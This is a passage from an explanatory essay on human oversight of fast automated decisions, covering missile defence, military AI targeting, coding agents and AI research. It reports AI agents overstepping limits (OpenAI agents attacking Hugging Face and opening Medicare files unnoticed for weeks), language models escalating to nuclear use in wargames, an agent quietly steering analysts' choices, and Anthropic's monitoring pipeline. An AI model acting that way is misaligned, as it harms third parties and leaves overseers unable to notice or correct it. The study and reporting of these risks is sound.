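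Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, of which these two, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine engagements of enemy missiles with some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The two errors amount to about one in every 20,000 of those flights. The system could identify almost every aircraft correctly and still hit a friendly one in nearly one of every five engagements. An operator who has watched thousands of friendly planes pass safely has little reason to doubt the next warning, although that warning is much less reliable than the system's overall record suggests.

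American forces were supposed to keep "positive human control" over such systems. Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. After Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq, the Army had reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took the decision back by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This shows that an armed force can withdraw a delegated power in the middle of a war. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of action. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles for Patriot to intercept. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, but it also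 judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage.

Pilots can make the same kind of mistake. In March 2026, during the American war against Iran, the US lost three F-15Es over Kuwait, though all six Americans aboard survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter of shooting down the jets.

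### The "battlefield singularity"

Some Chinese military writers expect other kinds of combat to become as fast as missile defence. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Kania (2017) reports in *Battlefield Singularity* that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, anticipated a "singularity" at which the human mind could no longer keep pace with combat. Commanders would then move from in the loop to on the loop, though they would still plan and hold ultimate authority.

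Kania traces some of this interest to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. PLA strategists took the match as a sign that AI could plan a war. But Go players can see the whole board, whereas the Patriot crew could not even see all of their own side's air traffic.

Kania found no official PLA strategy for AI and thought that views within the PLA probably differed. She acknowledged that much of her research was speculative, according to the NZ Herald. In CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), the analyst Jacob Stokes said that none of the PLA's weapons then appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. The "singularity" is therefore better evidence of what some officers expected in 2017 than of what China has built. The idea has also spread to Washington, where CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) uses the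 same term for a tipping point that Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, thinks is approaching fast.

Armies face a situation similar to the game between two banks. If one army waits a minute for a person to approve each attack and its enemy doesn't, the first army may lose the weapons it was about to use. But no regulator can charge both armies for delegating.

In the essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, dispute the belief that people will keep adding value in such a war. American planners expect people and machines to complement each other because each has abilities the other lacks, but Hill and Gerras argue that this ignores the conditions under which people would have to decide. Even a commander with excellent judgment will fall behind if requests arrive faster than she can read them, and each late answer makes the next one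 more out of date.

Hill and Gerras expect the commander to cope in ways that leave her with only nominal control. She might approve recommendations in bundles, accept them unread, or change the system's settings without permission so that it refers fewer decisions to her. They conclude that AI systems with the power to kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable". Their argument assumes that the commander can't slow the flow of decisions. This is true when missiles are heading towards her, but an army planning its own attack can often choose when to begin.

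### War games and escalation

If both sides delegate military decisions to machines, one side's machines could make a mistake and the other's could respond before any leader knows about it. No such war has happened, so researchers have looked for evidence in games.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Experts played out a crisis in a future East Asia where the United States, China and Japan all had weapons that could act by themselves. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues also warned that machines may be worse than people at recognising when an opponent is trying to calm things down. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

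Later studies let language models make the decisions. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had one model run eight imaginary countries, which chose over 14 turns among actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models this way, each in three starting situations. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

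Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of them. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

We can't tell from these two studies whether people would have done better, because neither had human players. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts who played through a crisis between the United States and China. Models simulating the same players agreed with the experts on many choices but were more aggressive on some.

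The studies with language models show how AI might behave as a head of state, though no government is known to have given it that role. They don't measure whether machines act too fast for leaders to keep up. Only RAND's game dealt with that directly.

### Twenty seconds for each target

A missile defence crew decides only whether to fire at something that seems to be coming towards it. People choosing whom to attack usually have hours or days, and a decision to go to war may take months. If speed were the only reason people were pushed out of military decisions, we would expect them to have kept firm control over the choice of targets.

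Israel's campaign in Gaza is the most disputed case. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 a day during the fighting in May 2021.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on another system, called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000. They said that in the early weeks of the war, a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. One officer, quoted by Hill and Gerras, said he had "zero added value as a human".

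The officers also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people on it. Checking that a target is male would catch only the women among them.

The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's directives.

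In both accounts a person stood between the computer's output and the strike, but the accounts disagree about what that person did. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the military's records. If the officers are right, their review was nominal, but machine speed had little to do with it. They described pressure from above to supply more targets, and no approaching missile forced them to decide in 20 seconds. In that respect their case is closer to Cigna's than to Rapier's.

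American forces have pursued a similar increase in volume. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. The corps estimated that, with AI software, about 20 people could match the work of a 2,000-person targeting staff from the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

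Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, and says that AI systems helped achieve this pace. We can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on each target, and planners may have chosen many of them before the war.

The article also describes two cases in which drones may have attacked without human control. A Ukrainian developer said that ten drones lost their communications link, then used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found a computer chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. The article doesn't include independent confirmation of either account.

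If these accounts are accurate, they suggest that armies take people out of decisions because of radio jamming as well as human slowness. An operator can't approve a shot when the enemy has jammed her radio link, however quickly she decides. Armies on a heavily jammed front therefore have a reason to remove people even from attacks that leave time for a person to decide.

### What else sets the pace of war

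The speed of machine decisions matters much more in some parts of a war than in others. A faster decision makes little difference when other steps take most of the time. If an aircraft needs four hours to refuel, rearm and fly to its target, choosing the target in one minute instead of 20 hardly matters. The same saving could be decisive for a drone already circling over a moving vehicle.

Identification also takes time, and a faster processor would not have fixed the Tornado's transponder. Lawyers may have to review a strike, and allies may have to agree to it. Governments delay on purpose to give an opponent time to back down.

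Commanders have their own reasons to limit autonomy, since an unpredictable weapon may kill their own troops, though a commander who is losing may accept that risk. The Air Force's response to the Patriot shootdowns is consistent with this caution, and CNAS reports that many Chinese experts worry about "untrustworthy" AI. The concern is greater for systems that keep learning in the field, because they may no longer behave as they did in tests before deployment.

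In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kahn (2025) sees AI as the next step in a long transfer of detailed work from soldiers to machines. Bombardiers in the Second World War used a mechanical aid to work out when to release a bomb. By the late 1990s, crews could enter coordinates and let the bomb steer itself. AI could similarly leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful.

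Kahn also thinks keeping a person at the controls can do harm. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps her hands off the stick because the computer sets the angle more reliably than she can. She remains responsible for the aircraft but gives up direct control for a few seconds. Kahn argues that armed forces should rely on testing, training and clear rules of responsibility, and that a "human in the loop" by itself gives a false sense of security.

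Her account describes what AI makes possible, but an army has to choose to use the saved time that way. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the army used it to strike more targets instead of weighing each one more carefully. The catapult also has a known best answer that engineers can program, whereas whether a man in a house is a lawful target, and how many neighbours an army may kill to reach him, are partly questions of law and conscience.

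### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For missile defence, that might mean a person decides to switch on automatic mode, while for a planned air strike a person might need to examine each target. The directive also requires testing and review, but a Pentagon official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

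Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

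On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law meant to define human judgment more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, step in and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and neither draft was law at the time.

Even existing principles don't always reach the people who build the systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review that Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published on 14 October. It surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, though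 some of the projects were still at an early stage. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

Governments have gone further to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The Senate draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though Liang notes that it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

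A promise that a person will decide does not give that person more time. An American president who gets warning of a nuclear attack may have only about ten minutes to respond. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he knew that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, which the system didn't take into account. A leader who has only an AI system's assessment and no way to check it could meet the terms of the Biden–Xi statement and still have little real choice.

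Talks on other autonomous weapons have moved slowly. A group of government experts in Geneva has negotiated under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate to finish by the end of 2026. Its draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase almost as flexible as the American one. In November 2025, 156 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the group to complete its work. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. The Geneva group decides by consensus, so either country could block a treaty there.

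## Are people becoming the slow step in software and AI research?

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that AI agents take through Anthropic's API, the service that lets other firms build on its models, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). No other field accounts for more than a few percent. Unlike people defending against a missile, programmers don't have to decide within seconds. If they are losing their part in decisions, the likelier causes are the volume of work and the time spent waiting for them.

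### One change, from request to release

Suppose customers complain that a bank's app rejects surnames with an apostrophe. A manager decides the fault is worth fixing and describes it to an AI agent. The agent finds the faulty code, rewrites it and runs some tests. It then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. A colleague reads and approves the proposal, the team merges the change into the shared code, and customers get it with the next release. If the new version breaks something, somebody has to notice and *revert* the change, which means taking it out.

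| Stage | What a person does | What can replace her |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Decides what to change and describes it | An agent that looks for faults and writes its own requests |
| Writing | Approves the agent's actions or interrupts it | A setting that approves every action |
| Review | Reads the change and approves it | An AI reviewer |
| Release | Chooses when customers get the change | A rule that releases whatever passes its tests |
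| Afterwards | Notices faults and reverts the change | Software that watches for errors |

A team can drop any of these human steps and keep the others. If an agent writes the fix in ten minutes and a person takes half an hour to review it, review is the slower step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has happened at Anthropic, which calls it a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

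### How often users approve, and how often they step in

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks users to approve each action, such as editing a file. Users approve 93 percent of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, but that rate doesn't show whether they read the requests.

As users gain experience, many stop approving each action ("in the loop") and instead monitor the agent and interrupt it when needed ("on the loop"). Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of them, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users.

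Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, since someone who approves every action in advance has less reason to interrupt. That is plausible, though Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers are comfortable checking it less. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in only about a third of interruptions. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed.

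Interrupting also works only while somebody is watching, and few people will watch a screen through the longest turns. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then shrank somewhat.

On Anthropic's API, 73 percent of agents' actions appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones, so people seem to supervise complex work less, even though its mistakes are probably harder to spot. But only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether its customers checked the work later.

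On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than its user interrupts it. When it stops, it offers a choice between approaches about a third of the time. These questions keep people involved in decisions they might otherwise miss, but the agent chooses which decisions to raise. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

Few people defend AI agents' constant requests for approval. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, prefers Anthropic's newer "auto mode", which lets software judge most actions, because "confirmation fatigue is real". But he worries about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. A tired user who clicks "OK" every few steps also gives little protection against them.

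### Human time as the scarce input

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, offers a way to measure how much work an agent takes over for each hour of human attention:

leverage = human work displaced ÷ (planning time + time spent on interruptions + review time)

If the surname fix would have taken a programmer four hours, and people spend ten minutes describing it, five answering the agent's questions and 30 reviewing the result, the leverage is 240 ÷ 45, or about 5.3. The table compares this with a feature that would have taken 40 hours, again with invented figures.

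| Task | Work displaced | Planning and questions | Review | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 5.3 |
| Large feature, review in proportion | 40 hours | 15 minutes | 300 minutes | 7.6 |
| Large feature, same review as the fix | 40 hours | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 53 |
| Large feature, no human review | 40 hours | 15 minutes | none | 160 |

Making a task ten times larger hardly raises leverage if people review it as thoroughly as the small one, but skipping the review raises leverage about twentyfold. The formula counts this as pure gain because it leaves out agent failure, which Loosmore lists among the problems still to solve. Until faults appeared, a firm that judged its teams by leverage would reward them for skipping review.

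Loosmore also argues that people must supply the information a task requires at some point, and can only choose when. If the manager says just "fix the surname field", the agent has to ask which characters to allow, or the reviewer may find that the app now accepts digits.

As an agent builds up memory of earlier work, it needs to ask fewer questions. Loosmore expects automatic checks to take over review as well, so both of these times approach zero. Planning time doesn't, because each new task contains something the agent could not have known:

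minimum planning time = new information in the task ÷ speed at which a person can convey it

Loosmore puts the limit for speech at about 20 bits per second, twice Zheng and Meister's figure for human behaviour in general. If the 40-hour feature contains 6,000 bits of new information, describing it aloud takes at least five minutes, so leverage can't exceed 480 however good the agent becomes.

This limit applies to one-time tasks. If a manager spends five minutes on an instruction that an agent follows every night for a year, she has spent less than a second on each run. Her instruction still sets the aim, as delegation requires, but she will need to revise it when circumstances change.

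*Leverage Laws* contains no measurements, and its claim that planning never disappears depends on people coming up with the tasks. If agents look for faults and write their own requests, nobody has to spend even five minutes on a task. People would then keep a role only if they insisted on choosing what gets done.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on code review comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

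The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, AI was writing about 90 percent of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. Other things also changed over those months, and in their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI use.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, partly because it had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

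Applying these percentages to the growth in volume shows what happened to the number of reviews:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed | 89 | about 211 |
| A person commented | 39 | about 65 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | about 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number that got no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, the same as before AI, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers may have checked those carefully and found no problems. We would also expect this pattern if they had no more time for reviewing.

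The company sped up by sending fewer changes to people, without making human review any faster, though its speed figures could easily hide this. As volume grew, the time taken by the slowest tenth of merged changes rose to at least about 66 hours at its peak, then fell. But among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

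There was no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. When He and colleagues adjusted for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to need a bug fix after an AI-written change than after other changes.

This could mean that the dropped reviews added little, or that the AI reviewers caught the same faults. But reverts measure only faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change, so they miss code that works but is hard to maintain. Colleagues also learn how the software works by reviewing it, so a company that reviews less may later have fewer people who can tell when an agent is wrong, as Bainbridge feared for automated plants.

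He and colleagues consider the company close to an ideal case because it had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. Developers gained much less when working on its older code. A bank with decades-old software would probably see a smaller surge, which would put less pressure on its reviewers.

Some firms have gone further and banned human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that "code must not be reviewed by humans". Opponents of such rules argue that a person must stay accountable at every step. Others would keep human review only for selected concerns. Like dividing loan files by how confident the system is, this last approach depends on knowing which cases are risky.

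### More code, fewer extra releases

More pull requests don't necessarily give customers more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. If both figures applied to the same team, it would do more than twice as much coding per release.

Much of the gain must be lost after the writing stage, and human review is an obvious candidate. But developers may also be making less important changes, or putting more changes into each release. A company might release its app once a month because customers dislike constant updates, however much code it has ready.

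*Working with AI*, an interview study by Anthropic's economists, covers about 300 uses of AI at 58 American companies, all Anthropic customers. The most common complaint was the volume of AI output that people must check, with 49 mentions compared with four for regulation, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. But checking cancelled out the time saved in only 5 percent of uses, and other steps limited the result in another 6 percent. More than half the uses had already increased the amount or quality of work. A firm can therefore benefit from AI even when people are the slow step.

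At one of these companies, staff who processed claims kept spending more than ten minutes checking each one, although two minutes was supposed to be enough with automation. The company had hoped to avoid 90 percent of its planned hiring. The magazine didn't report what the staff found in the extra time, so it's unclear whether two minutes was enough. Its account does show that workers can slow the loss of their role by refusing to work faster.

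### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic's own staff work with more agents than most people do. In October 2026 the company published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Nathan Wilmers and colleagues. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. These agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to answer. (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, gives this figure as a share of delays.)

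The share of sessions spent setting up and supervising agents rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the next spring. Inc. Russia reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working time just to read everything their agents produced in a day. Employees also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of that rise came from the company's growth, but meeting time rose 16 percent even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. This fits Lawrence's comparison to an engine on bicycle wheels, since people still have to agree with one another at human speed.

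The software engineer Lorin Hochstein notes that the study doesn't examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business (Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). A bank's printer also sits idle for most of the day, but that doesn't make the staff a bottleneck. An idle agent is a problem only if the work it could be doing is worth more than what its user is doing instead. The 80 percent figure is good evidence that people are slower than their agents, but it is a weak guide to how much value is lost while the agents wait.

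Some employees welcome the change. They say strategic work used to take a fifth of their time and is becoming 90 percent of the job. If they are right, they have given up writing code but still decide what to build.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The word has a narrower meaning here than it does in ordinary use. It comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains:

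- **AL0:** AI has no part in the work.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person.

More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. At AL4 a person still chooses the task and can stop it, so the 26 percent measures how much work Anthropic delegates. A researcher who delegates all her experiments may still decide which questions to study.

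Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. They might overrate Claude's part, or underrate it where staff wrote little about what Claude did. Researchers may also have begun to describe their work differently as using agents became normal. The rise from under 1 percent is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the exact level is uncertain until outsiders rate the same records.

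OpenAI reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. An agent that needs a researcher to correct it halfway through still saves her time, but without her the task would fail or stall. Such interventions are better evidence of a real human contribution than approval of the finished work.

People also still judge what counts as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the study shows that an agent can carry out a whole project without producing research that experts accept, a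 distinction the 26 percent figure doesn't capture.

Even when researchers make the choices themselves, their AI agent may influence what they choose. Anthropic researchers tested this with 50 professional data analysts, as the Russian-language news site The Insider described in October. The analysts used Claude Code to study whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advice programme. Four times they chose between two defensible methods, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A coin toss secretly determined which method the agent would argue for.

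The analysts chose the agent's method 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if it had no influence. When the agent disagreed with a view they had already stated, they changed their minds 60 percent of the time. Afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments as reasons for their choice, but only 15 percent mentioned that the arguments came from the agent.

The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so ordinary agents probably have less influence. Both methods were also reasonable, so an analyst lost little by deferring to the agent. But research involves many choices of this kind, and an agent used by thousands of researchers could shift all their results in the same direction, as a popular chatbot could shift people's private decisions.

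### Has AI research itself become faster?

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

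More output per researcher may not make the models improve faster, because experiments also take computing power and time. In September Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its progress. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and late October. In November it concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

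The two findings may not conflict. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reports that METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. That would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, just short of doubling it. Both numbers are too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below double.

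METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work could soon matter more. In informal polls, some employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. If they are even roughly right, most of that speedup is lost between the individual researcher's work and the finished model. Human decisions may be part of the reason, but METR's estimate can't separate their effect from the time experiments take.

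Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that publishing the evidence could help others speed up. METR also relied on an index of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

### Nine days and six weeks

A person who lets agents run and steps in when something goes wrong first has to notice the problem. In two incidents in 2026, that took OpenAI more than a week. Agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Another agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurer, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later.

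People at OpenAI didn't know that it was time to step in, which is the difficulty Wiener described. Human reaction time can't explain delays this long, and people could act once they knew. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would take almost 78,000 actions in nine days.

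Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay, and these became known because they were serious. Problems that staff catch within minutes rarely reach the news. But the incidents do show that people can be nominally on the loop for weeks without knowing what they would need to stop.

Anthropic uses software to find problems sooner. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week. Other software sorts through those, and about 50 reach a person.

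Reading all 100,000 records at five minutes each would take more than 200 people working full-time. Anthropic employs over 3,500, so it could do some of this reading, though the work would be dull and most of the records probably harmless. Staff who see only 50 have time to study each one carefully, but they depend on the software's ranking for what they know about the rest.

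## Would people who no longer make the decisions lose control?

The Anthropic staff who read about 50 flagged records a week make almost none of their agents' decisions, but the company can still give the agents different work or switch them off. Whether people in that position have lost control depends on what control means.

### Setting goals and getting them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing on the subject doesn't define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly within reach and then reliably achieve them. A goal that would come true anyway doesn't count, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over the sunrise. The definition doesn't specify who makes the decisions along the way.

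To achieve a goal, a person or a machine must repeatedly observe the situation, decide what to do, act and check what changed. Somebody must also be able to change the goal if it proves impossible or circumstances shift. The cycle needs enough capacity to cope with obstacles. A heater too weak for a blizzard can't keep a room warm, and neither can a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. Everyone who does part of the work must also pursue goals that fit the overall one.

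In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company chooses the routes and pays bonuses for meeting targets, while each driver decides how to drive the truck and unload the parcels. The company still gets its parcels delivered, just as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep. Giving up control of details can even improve control of results, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox. For example, an expert who needs permission for every step may never find the best solution to a hard problem.

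A bank that delegates lending to an AI system could hand over any part of the cycle:

| Part of the cycle | What the AI system does | What the directors need in order to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Drafts a lending policy | Enough understanding to reject or change it |
| Observing | Reports losses and complaints | Another source that could contradict the report |
| Deciding | Approves or refuses each loan | Results that show whether the policy works |
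| Acting | Pays out the money | A way to stop payments |

The directors can let the system make and carry out every decision and still control the bank's lending. Letting it do the observing too is riskier, because errors in its reports can hide failures in the other steps. If the directors also adopt whatever policy the system drafts, the bank may make money, but it's hard to say in what sense they control it. Chin and colleagues see this danger in companies that adopt AI-written strategies. Such strategies tend to favour what is easy to measure, such as revenue growth, so a company's stated goals may drift away from what its owners value even if no single decision is clearly wrong.

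People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if litigants swamp a court with AI-fabricated evidence, the judges may no longer be able to establish the facts.

### Owners, voters and patients

Most people already depend on decisions they don't make. A patient under anaesthetic decides nothing during her operation, but she chose the surgeon, agreed to the operation and will find out whether it worked. Shareholders leave prices and suppliers to a company's managers, and voters leave thousands of regulations to officials. Someone with ten shares or one vote has very little influence alone, but we don't usually say that anyone has taken control from her.

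These arrangements depend on safeguards that people seldom have to think about. The patient can get a second opinion from a surgeon with no ties to the first. Her surgeon fears lawsuits and needs patients to earn a living. He also understands without being told that she would rather keep a bad knee than take a large risk of dying to have it repaired. People who think AI is different expect each of these safeguards to weaken.

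### The child who inherits a company

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to guide him. He must hire someone to run it based on an interview or work trial he designs himself, without references. The applicants can all give answers he likes, but some sincerely want to help him, some want to please him in the short term, whatever that does to the company, and some want its wealth for themselves.

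The child has every formal power and can dismiss the manager, but he can't tell whether he should. Cotra compares him to people who train an AI system more capable than themselves and can reward only what looks good to them.

Unlike the child, AI developers can run the same system through thousands of invented situations, study its internal workings and have other systems check its answers. These methods help less if the system can recognise a test or if the checkers share its faults. But the child will grow up, while the gap between people and AI systems may keep widening.

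### A CEO at one fiftieth of the company's speed

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, describes a human CEO who is slow as well as outmatched in *Control Inversion* (2025). She experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her rapidly expanding company.

Suppose a company's staff are AI agents that work 50 times as fast as people and never stop. During the CEO's eight-hour day, they do 400 hours of work, or fifty working days' worth. In the 16 hours before she returns, they do another hundred days' worth. If she spends twenty minutes on a question, the delay is equivalent to almost 17 hours at the agents' pace. For a board that meets every three months, the equivalent gap between meetings is about twelve years.

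If every eight hours of work produced ten questions for the CEO, she would receive 1,500 a day. At twenty minutes each, she could answer 24 in an eight-hour day, so her staff would have to settle more than 98 percent without her.

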